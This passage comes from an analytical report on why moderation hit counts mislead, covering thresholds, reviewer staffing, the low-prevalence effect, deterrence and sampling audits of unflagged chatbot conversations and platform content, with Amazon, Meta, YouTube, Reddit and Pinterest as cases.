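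To divide Amazon's increase between the two causes, we would need the number of items scanned and the precision in both years. Amazon has published only the precision for 2025, but the 2025 figures suggest that volume mattered a great deal. "Billions" means at least two billion items, so the scan wrongly flagged at most about 0.055% of harmless ones, compared with 0.072% for the screen in the report's first table. If Amazon had run the same scan on 10 million typical items from this data, it would have flagged at most about 5,500 and confirmed at most about 22.

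If Amazon had set a threshold strict enough to exclude every false positive, it would have reported at most 4,376 items from the same data, 250 times fewer than it did. It might have reported even fewer, because the stricter threshold could also have excluded some real matches.

The count of 4,376 confirmed items doesn't measure how much CSAM the scan missed. An over-inclusive threshold probably helped Amazon catch altered copies of known images, but the company has not published an estimate of recall. Amazon also scanned only for known material. New photographs and AI-generated images have no match in the database, so even a scan that found every known image could leave them in the training data.

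Amazon's reports will probably fall sharply in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the amount of CSAM on the web. The company has added filters to reduce false positives. It also now has people confirm each detection on the public web before reporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Human confirmation doesn't change what the scan flags, but the filters might, and they could remove some real matches along with the false ones.

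### Meta's surge in nudity enforcement

A similar change at Meta affected posts that people could see. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute considers three explanations: users posted more violating content, Meta got better at catching it, or Meta started removing more posts that were within the rules. Because appeals stayed level while successful appeals more than doubled, Davy concludes that at least some of the additional actions were wrongful.

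That seems right, but it doesn't show that Meta became less precise. Because enforcement doubled, successful appeals per action may have risen only slightly.

Published prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of views that go to violating content, helps distinguish between the other two explanations. It fell for nudity on both Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) attributes the fall to adjustments in its detection technology. If users had posted more nudity, prevalence would more likely have risen. We would expect a lower threshold to produce this combination of more enforcement, more wrongful removals and lower prevalence. But Meta doesn't say whether it lowered a threshold or changed the technology in some other way.

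Changes of this kind are common. The same report picks out three other movements:

- Published prevalence of violent and graphic content rose on Instagram as Meta adjusted its detection.
- Enforcement against drug content on Instagram fell because Meta had been removing too much.
- Enforcement against child sexual exploitation on Instagram returned to normal after a spike in viral posts.

Meta attributed three of the four changes, including the one for nudity, to its own adjustments, and the other to what people had posted.

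### When the rules change

A company's screening figures also depend on which content the rules cover. The REPORT Act, a 2024 US law, required online platforms to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children in the same way as CSAM. Platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year under the law. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes the 12-fold increase to the law and calls the new total more realistic. If that is right, most of the increase consists of cases that would previously have gone unreported.

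Meta loosened its rules in January 2025. According to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, the company narrowed its definition of a violation, particularly for hate speech. It also stopped looking for less serious violations and waited for users to report them, but kept searching for the most serious and illegal content.

Narrowing the definition of a violation lowers Meta's published prevalence figure, even if the posts stay the same, because fewer of the views it samples count as violating. Searching for fewer violations raises the figure because more of them stay on view.

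Suppose the 10 million conversations in the running example were posts, and the company started with the screen that catches 800 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. New rules then permit 400 of those 1,000. If the screen still catches 80% of the remaining 600, hits fall from 800 to 480 and misses from 200 to 120. The company now leaves up 520 posts that the old rules prohibited (the 120 misses and the 400 newly permitted posts), even though the drop in misses makes screening appear to have improved.

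Suppose the company also searches less and catches only half of the 600. Counted by the new rules, it misses 300, up 50% from the original 200. Counted by the old rules, it misses 700, or 3.5 times as many as before.

Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while published prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most types of violation. The drop in mistakes helps people whose posts Meta would have wrongly removed, but we would expect a drop whenever a company acts on less content, just as raising the threshold from 3 to 4 removed nearly all the false positives in the example.

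Meta cited its published prevalence figures to show that this didn't lead to more misses. Prevalence is the right kind of evidence because it covers content the company left up, and some of the figures did get worse. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called both increases small, which is true as a share of all views, but using the middle of each range, prevalence rose by roughly 15% for bullying and harassment and 40% for violent and graphic content.

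SMEX argues that the true increases may be larger, because Meta now measures against looser rules. This objection is strong for hate speech, where the definition changed most clearly, but weaker for graphic violence and bullying unless Meta also redefined those categories. SMEX is probably mistaken when it suggests that prevalence also looks lower because Meta's systems now detect fewer violations, since the labelled sample includes posts that those systems never flagged.

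GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, reported a noticeable increase in harmful content after the January changes. Its account and Meta's could both be accurate if Meta's rules now allow much of what GLAAD considers harmful. Meta could test this by labelling one sample of views under both the old and new rules. In the example, the company left up 120 posts that the new rules prohibit and 520 that the old rules prohibited, and labelling a sample both ways would reveal the difference.

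## How staffing and coverage move the hit count

At threshold 3, the classifier in the running example flags about 14,000 of the 10 million conversations each month, including 500 of the 1,000 dangerous ones. So far we have assumed that the company screens everything and that reviewers read every flag and judge it correctly. Without those assumptions, the number of hits also depends on how many reviewers the company employs and which traffic it screens.

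### Four shares multiplied together

Where flags need human confirmation, a dangerous conversation becomes a hit only if the monitor examines it, the classifier flags it, a reviewer opens the flag and the reviewer recognises the danger. The recall of the whole process is the product of four shares:

end-to-end recall = coverage × classifier recall × share of flags reviewed × reviewer recall

Each share applies only to the dangerous conversations that passed the previous step.

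Suppose coverage is complete, reviewers make no mistakes, and the team has time to read 3,500 flags a month, a quarter of the total, picked at random. It would confirm about a quarter of the 500 dangerous conversations among all the flags, or 125. A team twice as large would confirm about 250, doubling the hit count even though the traffic hadn't changed.

If coverage and reviewer recall are each 90% and the team still reads a quarter of the flags, hits fall from 125 to about 101:

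1,000 × 90% × 50% × 25% × 90% ≈ 101

This company could truthfully say that it screens 90% of its traffic and that its reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous conversations they read, but it finds only one dangerous conversation in ten. Reading every flag would add about 304 hits, compared with about 11 if reviewers recognised every dangerous conversation they already read.

The correct input to the formula is the share of *dangerous* conversations that the monitor examines, which may be lower than the share of all traffic it examines. If the unscreened 10% of traffic contained half of the dangerous conversations, hits would fall from 101 to about 56.

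When reviewers can't read every flag, coverage can grow or shrink a lot without changing the number of hits. If the company in the simpler example stopped screening half of its traffic, the classifier would flag about 7,000 conversations, 250 of them dangerous. The team would still read 3,500 flags, now half of the total, and would still confirm about 125 dangerous conversations.

Unread flags can also turn into hits later. The team that reads a quarter of the flags leaves about 375 dangerous conversations in the queue each month. If temporary staff cleared three months of backlog, they would confirm about 1,125 old cases, and hits would jump that month even though users' behavior had not changed.

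Changes of this size have happened. OpenAI cited greater review capacity as one reason for its 79-fold rise in child-safety reports. On Reddit, where volunteers do much of the moderating, *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed one in twenty rule-breaking comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. Even if people had posted the same number of such comments in both years, removals would have doubled.

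### Reviewing the highest scores first

A team that can't read every flag will usually do better to start with the conversations that the classifier scores highest. With the bell curves from the three-threshold example, the two methods compare as follows:

| Flags reviewed | Hits, random order | Hits, highest scores first | Extra hits from the last step, highest scores first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
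| 3,500 | 125 | 338 | 338 |
| 7,000 | 250 | 416 | 78 |
| 10,500 | 375 | 464 | 48 |
| 13,998 (all) | 500 | 500 | 36 |

Reviewing flags from the highest score down instead of in random order raises hits from 125 to 338 with the same staff and traffic. Extra staff then find fewer cases each because they read the less suspicious flags, so doubling the team raises hits by 23% instead of 100%.

The same pattern makes staff cuts look smaller than they are. If the company halved a team that read 7,000 flags in order of score, hits would fall by only 19%, from 416 to 338. A reader who assumed hits were proportional to staffing might conclude that the company had cut its staff by about a fifth, or that users were behaving slightly better.

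Companies can also match the number of flags to the team's capacity. TSPA advises doing this, and notes that a platform can raise or lower the classifier's threshold to do it. In the example, a threshold of about 3.42 would produce 3,500 flags, and the team would again confirm 338 cases. The company could then announce that people review every flag, but end-to-end recall would still be 34%, the same as if the threshold had stayed at 3 and the team had read only the top quarter of the queue.

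Some rankings are not designed to maximise hits. In 2020 Facebook began ranking content for review by how severe it might be and how many people were seeing it, according to its *Press Call Transcript* (2020). A team that reviews a few possible suicides may confirm fewer cases than one that works through obvious spam, but do much more good.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated this kind of review with tweets from a single day in September 2022. They ranked the tweets by combining a classifier's hatefulness score with the engagement each tweet received in its first ten minutes, and simulated moderators worked down the list. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported for each language, this prevented on average only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with reported staffing.

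The average covers large differences between languages. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the engagement in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result because of its tweet volume and weaker classifiers. At the reported staffing levels, Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese went almost unmoderated, so low removal counts in those languages would have been poor evidence that hate speech was rare.

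The simulation probably understates what a given number of moderators could do, because Tonneau and colleagues deliberately assumed a slower review process than platforms are likely to use. They also had to use publicly available classifiers, and Twitter's own may have ranked tweets better.

### Reviewers miss more when cases are rare

The last of the four shares, reviewer recall, may depend on how often reviewers see something dangerous. Studies of visual search have found that people are more likely to miss a target, such as a weapon in a bag, when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

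Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Fleck and Mitroff obtained a similar result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among 3 to 18 pictured objects, and pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Half of them could also press a third key to correct their previous answer.

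| Share of images with a tool | Missed, without corrections | Missed, with corrections |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often noticed the rare tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, letting people correct their answers didn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as particularly stubborn. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images.

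Trained people can still show the prevalence effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in new airport staff, and other researchers have found it in radiologists. But the evidence on radiologists is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large laboratory study from 2003 that found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

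The rarity of a particular kind of target may also matter. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. A moderator who sees fraud every hour and a request about a biological weapon once a year could likewise be more likely to miss the weapon request.

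Moderators usually judge one item at a time, so experiments in which people classify single images are closer to their work than experiments in which people search for hidden objects. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

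Taking the majority vote of seven students made misses slightly more common, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most individuals do. If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of recognising a dangerous item, the chance that at least two out of three recognise it is about 35%. A second or third reviewer therefore helps less than one might expect if they all tend to answer "harmless".

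It is uncertain how much of this applies to people who read text. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds, while a moderator may spend minutes on a conversation and already knows that the classifier flagged it. Many moderation errors also come from misjudging what a message means, which an experiment with pictures of tools doesn't test. The nearest evidence is an experiment with 300 email interactions per participant, in which attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common. So the effect probably runs in the same direction for text, at least where reviewers work quickly, but we wouldn't expect the same percentages.

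When a category is vague, rarity can also cause the opposite error. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check identity documents, discusses an experiment in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. As blue dots became rarer, people started calling some purple dots blue. Moderators might apply a vague rule more broadly as clear violations became rarer, and the number of hits would then fall more slowly than the number of dangerous conversations.

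The prevalence that matters for a moderator is the share of dangerous items in the review queue, which is the precision of the flags. Lowering the threshold reduces this share. In the example, it falls from 3.6% at threshold 3 to 0.4% at threshold 2. If the company could review every flag and reviewer recall stayed at 90%, the move to threshold 2 would raise hits from 450 to 757. If recall fell to 70% because dangerous conversations had become so rare in the queue, hits would rise only to 589, and more than half of the expected gain would be lost.

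Companies can partly counteract this. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous. The platform mixes in images with known answers to give workers feedback. When half of the feedback images showed cancer, instead of 20%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. More frequent targets helped in visual search too, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they also increased false alarms.

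### When Facebook and YouTube sent reviewers home

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Facebook sent its content reviewers home and relied more on automated systems. YouTube made a similar change. Removals fell in some categories but rose sharply in others, so the number of hits did not simply follow staffing.

The figures below show how many pieces of content Facebook acted on. They come from Facebook's *CSER Data Snapshots* (2020) and two reports by Facebook's Guy Rosen, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

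| Category | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6M | 22.5M | 22.1M |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4M | 15.1M | 19.2M |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6M | 9.5M | 12.4M |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0M | 0.48M | 1.0M |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3M | 0.28M | 1.3M |

The drop in Instagram's actions on suicide and self-injury content is the clearest sign of a staffing effect. Actions fell by almost 80% when reviewers left, but were back at their old level the next quarter. People are unlikely to have posted that much less of this material in the spring and then almost five times as much in the summer. Rosen also said at the time that fewer reviewers had led to fewer actions.

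He gave two reasons why these categories depended so heavily on people. The material is too graphic for moderators to review easily at home with their families around. Facebook's systems can also apply one reviewer's decision to many other pieces of content, so each lost review can mean many fewer removals.

Suicide and self-injury content on Facebook itself shows the danger of attributing too much to the pandemic. Actions fell from 1.7 million to 911,000 when the reviewers were away, but they had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million in the previous quarter, most of which came before Facebook sent anyone home. (Meta later corrected some of its 2020 counts for this category, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*.)

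The hate speech count moved in the opposite direction. Facebook had expanded its automated detection and removal in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian, and then in English, Spanish and Burmese. In the formula's terms, coverage and classifier recall rose and the share of flags reviewed by people fell, but automated removal made human review less important. Lockdown may also have changed how much hate speech people posted, and Facebook changed its staffing and technology at nearly the same time, so we can't separate these causes using the counts alone.

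Facebook's actions against violent and graphic content fell by about 40% in one quarter during the pandemic. The pandemic also prevented Facebook from calculating the prevalence figure it publishes for that content, so readers couldn't tell from Facebook's figures whether users were seeing more of it that quarter.

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company could have limited removals to what its reduced staff could check, but this would have left more violating videos up. YouTube instead let its automated systems remove more videos without human review. Removals more than doubled from the previous quarter, and more than tripled for content its systems flagged as possible violent extremism or child endangerment.

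In the running example, suppose the company used to review all 13,998 flags and ban the 500 dangerous users, then lost three-quarters of its reviewers. If it still required a reviewer to confirm each ban and chose flags to review at random, bans would fall to 125. If it instead banned everyone the classifier flagged, bans would rise to 13,998, including 13,498 mistaken ones.

YouTube's appeals suggest that its additional removals included many mistakes. Appeals rose from 166,000 in the previous quarter to 325,000, and the company reinstated 161,000 videos, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The share of successful appeals rose from 25% to 50%. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the reinstated videos were at most 1.5% of those removed, and nobody knows how many of the other removals were wrong.

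At Facebook, which owns Instagram, the number of restored posts depended on whether users could appeal. EFF, an American digital rights group, compared the figures for alleged terrorist content. Instagram received about 8,100 appeals in the first quarter and none in the second, when users couldn't appeal. It restored 690 posts in the first quarter and 70 in the second, although it removed only slightly fewer posts in the second. On Facebook, restored posts in the same category rose from 199,200 to 533,000, all without an appeal, because the company was correcting some errors on its own. The drop on Instagram therefore isn't evidence that its removals had become more accurate.

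### Deterrence and displacement

More effort can also lower the number of hits. If users learn that a service detects and bans misuse, some may give up, leaving fewer dangerous conversations to find.

To see how this could work, suppose that 1,000 dangerous conversations would take place each month without any screening, and that every percentage point of end-to-end recall deters 1% of them. (Real users won't follow so neat a rule.) The number of hits first rises with recall and then falls:

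| End-to-end recall | Dangerous conversations | Hits | Misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The weak screen and the strong one both record 160 hits, but the weak one misses 16 times as many dangerous conversations. A company that improved its recall from 50% to 80% would see hits fall by more than a third, and could easily mistake the improvement for a decline in detection. A manager judged by the number of bans would have a reason to prefer the weaker screen.

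The benefit depends on whether the people who leave stop. They may instead move to a competitor, a model that runs on their own computer or a part of the same service that the company doesn't screen. If everyone in the table who appears deterred carries on elsewhere, there are still 1,000 dangerous conversations, and either screen catches 160 of them and leaves 840 uncaught. At 20% recall, the screen misses 640 of those and the other 200 take place elsewhere, while at 80% recall, it misses 40 and the other 800 take place elsewhere.

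Users can also stay on the service and change their wording. If dangerous conversations in the three-threshold example scored around 2 instead of 3 after this change, a threshold of 3 would flag 159 of the 1,000 instead of 500. A team that read a random quarter of the flags would then find about 40 hits instead of 125. The drop would look like deterrence to anyone who saw only the hit count, even though these users had not left.

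Bans can also raise the hit count when banned users return. Monika Bickert, then Facebook's vice president of content policy, told reporters in 2020 that banned organisations tried to evade detection or return to the platform. If a company bans one user under ten different accounts, it records ten banned accounts, and an eleventh account that it fails to recognise adds nothing to the count.

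## Sampling the content that was let through

The most direct way to measure how much a screen misses is to check what it let through. In a *sampling audit*, a company picks unflagged conversations at random, has people label each one as dangerous or harmless, and uses the results to estimate how much of all the unflagged traffic is dangerous. The selection doesn't depend on the classifier's scores, so a well-disguised request is as likely to be sampled as any other unflagged conversation.

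The calculation has two steps:

estimated misses = (dangerous items in the sample ÷ items in the sample) × all items let through

estimated recall = hits ÷ (hits + estimated misses)

Take the running example as it stood at the start, with 800 hits, 200 misses and 9,992,000 conversations let through. If the company labelled a million of those conversations and found 20 dangerous ones, it would estimate that it had missed about 200 and that its recall was 80%. (This assumes that reviewers have checked every flag. If they haven't, the company also has to sample its flagged conversations to estimate the number of hits.)

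Labeling more flagged items can't replace sampling the unflagged ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a formal proof. It rests on the fact that the labels on flagged items would be the same whether the unflagged items were all harmless or all dangerous.

### What 10,000 labels can show

A million labels is far more than most companies would pay for, so suppose the company labels 10,000. At a rate of about one dangerous conversation in 50,000, it would find 0.2 misses on average, so it would usually find none.

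| Misses found in 10,000 labels | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 82% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 999 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1,998 | 29% |

If the company repeated the audit many times, its estimates of the misses would average 200, but no single audit can produce an estimate close to 200. Its estimates of recall would average about 90%, although the true recall is 80%.

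A company that finds nothing should therefore report an upper limit on its misses instead of an estimate of zero. The *rule of three* gives one. If a share p of the let-through conversations is dangerous, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n harmless labels and no dangerous ones, the company can be 95% confident that the escape rate is at most about 3/n. (If companies always used this rule, they would set the limit too low no more than one time in twenty.)

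For 10,000 labels, the limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 of the conversations let through, so recall could be anywhere from about 21% to 100%.

Even so, the audit would tell apart the two services we compared earlier, which had the same flag rate, precision and number of hits but missed 200 and 39,200 dangerous conversations. A sample of 10,000 would probably contain no misses from the first service and about 39 from the second. An audit of this size can detect a very bad screen, but it can't distinguish a good screen from a mediocre one.

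### How many labels a useful estimate needs

The precision of the estimate depends on how many misses the auditors find. For rare items, the relative standard error, which is the typical size of the error as a share of the true number, is about 1 divided by the square root of the number found. Finding 25 misses gives a standard error of 20%, and finding 100 gives 10%. To find 100 of its 200 misses, the company would have to label about 5 million conversations, half of its monthly traffic. (That formula treats the pool as unlimited. If we allow for the fact that the company never labels the same conversation twice, the number falls to about 3.3 million.)

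Wei and colleagues, who tested the keyword filter on comments from news sites, calculated how many more labels auditors need as violations become rarer. Estimating the violation rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes 865 labels if one item in ten is a violation, about 9,500 if it is one in a hundred and about 96,000 if it is one in a thousand. The same formula gives 4.8 million labels at the running example's escape rate.

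Their annotators labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, 5 million labels would take over 8,000 hours, and chatbot conversations can be much longer than comments. A language model could do the labelling for far less money, but when only one conversation in 50,000 is dangerous, harmless conversations mislabelled as dangerous would far outnumber the real cases even if the model made mistakes on only a tiny share.

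The company may not need such a precise estimate. Even with an error of 20% in the number of misses, it would place its recall between 77% and 83%. Or it might settle for showing that it missed no more than 1,000 conversations. By the rule of three, this requires labeling about 30,000 conversations and finding all of them harmless. But a screen that missed 200 conversations would have only a 55% chance of passing this test, because a sample of 30,000 would often include at least one of them.

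The company could also combine smaller audits. If it labelled 10,000 conversations a month for a year, it would have 120,000 labels and would expect to find two or three misses. The combined estimate would still be rough, and it would be an average over a year in which the classifier and the users' behaviour might both have changed.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

A company can label fewer conversations by using the classifier's scores. Conversations just below the threshold are more likely to be dangerous than those near the bottom, so auditors can divide the let-through traffic into bands by score and sample some bands more heavily. In this method, called *stratified sampling*, they estimate the misses in each band separately and add up the results.

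Suppose 160 of the 200 misses are in the top-scoring 1% of the conversations that were let through. The company labels 10,000 conversations from that 1% and another 10,000 from the rest.

| | Top-scoring 1% | Other 99% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations let through | 99,920 | 9,892,080 |
| Actual misses | 160 | 40 |
| Misses expected in 10,000 labels | 16 | 0.04 |
| Conversations each label represents | 10 | 989 |
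| Likely result | about 160 misses estimated | none found, up to about 3,000 possible |

The company would typically find 16 misses among the labels in the top band. It could then be 95% confident that the band contained at least 100 misses, and therefore that the screen's recall was no more than about 89%. If it had spread all 20,000 labels evenly over the let-through traffic, it would probably have found no misses and could not have ruled out that the screen had caught everything.

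Reviewers would almost certainly find no misses among the items they labeled in the other 99%, but by the rule of three, there could still be about 3,000. So the company would have a much better lower bound on its number of misses, but its upper bound would barely improve.

The usual formula for a confidence interval can hide this gap. When auditors find no misses in a band, the formula assigns that band no uncertainty. Here it would give a range of about 80 to 240 total misses, which happens to include the true number. But if the other 99% contained 1,000 misses instead of 40, the auditors would still find none there 36% of the time, and the formula would then give the same range.

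The theory suggests that cleverer sampling can't fully solve this problem. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any valid audit that can show there are fewer than m misses needs a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of items let through divided by m. This holds even if nothing was missed, the auditors can also label every flagged item, and they choose each new item based on the labels so far. The company could set a lower limit by assuming that few dangerous conversations get low scores, but people who disguise their requests are trying to get low scores.

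Scores still reduce the number of labels needed for a precise estimate. The company could label the whole top band and find all 160 misses there. It would then need to label about 990,000 items from the rest, where it would find about four misses, each representing ten. The standard error of the total would be about 20 misses, or 10%. This takes 1.1 million labels instead of 5 million, and nine-tenths of them are used to estimate the 40 misses outside the top band.

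Wei and colleagues simulated a more modest version on the news comments, where 4.1% of the comments left up by the keyword filter were toxic. Random sampling needed 2,247 labels to come within 20% of that rate. They then used a language model to divide the comments into eight equal groups by score, labelled 50 from each group as a pilot, and used the remaining labels on the groups where the pilot results were most mixed. This needed about 940 labels, or about 1,240 when a much simpler classifier based on single words replaced the language model.

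A poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because people still decide whether each sampled comment is toxic. The pilot stage wouldn't work in the running example, however, because labeling fifty items per group would almost certainly turn up nothing in any group, and the company wouldn't learn where to look.

Whichever design it uses, the company can't reuse its sample after changing the screen. If it retrained the classifier on the 16 misses it found, the new classifier would probably catch all 16, and an estimate based on the old sample would put the number of misses in the top band at zero. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore require companies to fix the screen before anyone looks at the audit labels, and to draw a fresh sample after each redesign.

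### Personal attacks on Reddit

Wei and colleagues also tried stratified sampling on Reddit. They collected comments from six communities in December 2022, labelled 400 from each and estimated how many of the comments still visible were personal attacks. They compared that estimate with the share of comments that moderators had removed.

| Community | Visible comments that were personal attacks | Comments removed, for any reason | Estimated recall |
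|---|---:|---:|---:|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The recall figures are upper bounds, because Wei and colleagues couldn't read most of the removed comments and counted all of them as personal attacks. This matters most for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten of its removed comments was a personal attack, its recall was about 34%.

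The confidence intervals also look too narrow. Wei and colleagues give 81% to 86% for r/legaladvice, but they must have found about 6 personal attacks among 400 comments. They calculated that coming within 20% of the true rate would take about 5,000 labels. Treating the 400 comments as a simple random sample gives a range of roughly 70% to 93%, and that range doesn't account for why moderators removed the other comments.

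The low figures are more convincing. Even if every removal is counted as a personal attack, and with a wider interval of about 7% to 14%, moderators of r/politics left up most of the personal attacks. The removals alone could not have shown this. Wei and colleagues needed only 400 labels to find this because personal attacks were common there, making up about one in fourteen visible comments.

### Daily samples at Pinterest

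The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses a more flexible version of the same idea. Farooq, Manickavasagam and Dobi (2025), in *How Pinterest Built a Real‑Time Radar for Violative Content using AI*, explain how the company estimates each day's published prevalence, the share of views that went to images breaking its rules. Pinterest used to run large prevalence studies only about every six months, with at least two people reviewing each image. Now a language model that can process images does most of the labelling, and people check some of its labels.

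Pinterest gives each image its own chance of selection instead of dividing images into bands. The chance is based on the number of views multiplied by a risk score from the models that remove content. Pinterest then corrects for the uneven selection with *inverse-probability weights*, so an image that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 images. The risk score affects which images Pinterest labels, but not whether they count as violations. Images without a score get the day's median score so that new content can still enter the sample.

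Pinterest's later paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), reports that adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the samples by 6 to 11 times over sampling by views alone in three policy areas. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 images a day in each area, enough to detect week-to-week changes of about 5% to 6.5%.

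The paper also shows that relying too heavily on the scores can make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew samples of 10,000. Using the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Squaring the score, which favours high-risk items more strongly, narrowed it by about another 15%. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because low-scoring items then had so little chance of selection that the few in the sample carried very large weights.

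The running example has the same problem. If the auditors found a single miss in the bottom 99%, it would count as 989 misses and raise the estimate from 160 to about 1,150.

When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk scores less accurate, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the intervals became 27% to 63% wider. This is an advantage of weighted sampling over trusting the classifier. If a classifier gets worse at recognising violations, it will produce fewer hits, which can be mistaken for a drop in violations, while the weighted sample will only become less precise.

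Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but the violations it measures must be much more common than the dangerous conversations in the running example. In one policy area, it can detect a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day. By the paper's rule of thumb, this takes the equivalent of almost 900 violations in each day's sample. A random sample of 10,000 conversations in the running example would contain 0.2 dangerous ones on average. For rarer violations, Dobi and colleagues suggest labelling more items or combining the results over a week, but neither would make up a difference that large.

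### How Meta and YouTube sample views

Meta and YouTube also sample views to produce the prevalence estimates they publish. Facebook pointed out in 2019 that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post seen once. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely, for example in Groups rather than in the main feed. Two people may review the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides.

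Meta publishes the result as a range, such as 0.18% to 0.20% of views for nudity. A range that narrow would take about 730,000 labels with simple random sampling, which helps to explain why Meta stratifies. For very rare violations, Meta finds too few cases to give a range, so it publishes only an upper limit, and it gives 0.04% for terrorist propaganda as an example. By the rule of three, a company could state that limit after labelling 7,500 random views and finding no violations. If it labelled 15,000 and again found none, the limit would fall to 0.02%, even if the content on the platform had not changed.

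YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. The company estimates it by having reviewers check a sample of viewed videos, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Google hired Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the method, and he called it "thoroughly sensible", according to Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). Barnett interviewed Google's data scientists and studied company documents and illustrative summary data, so his assessment supports the method's design more than any particular figure.

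Wei and colleagues suggest that large platforms may already combine prevalence with the number of removals to calculate recall internally. But prevalence measured from a sample of views is the share of views that went to violations, while removals are a count of posts. To calculate recall by views, a company would have to know how many views each removed post would have received if it had stayed up. To calculate recall by posts, it would have to give every post the same chance of being sampled, or weight the sample to correct for unequal chances.

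### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have used sampling audits for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones, often with the help of a classifier. *Elusion* is the fraction of unreviewed documents that are relevant, so it corresponds to the escape rate. In an elusion test, lawyers draw a random sample of the unreviewed documents and check how many are relevant.

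*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents. A sample of that size can estimate elusion with a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes eDiscovery companies for implying that the same margin applies to recall.

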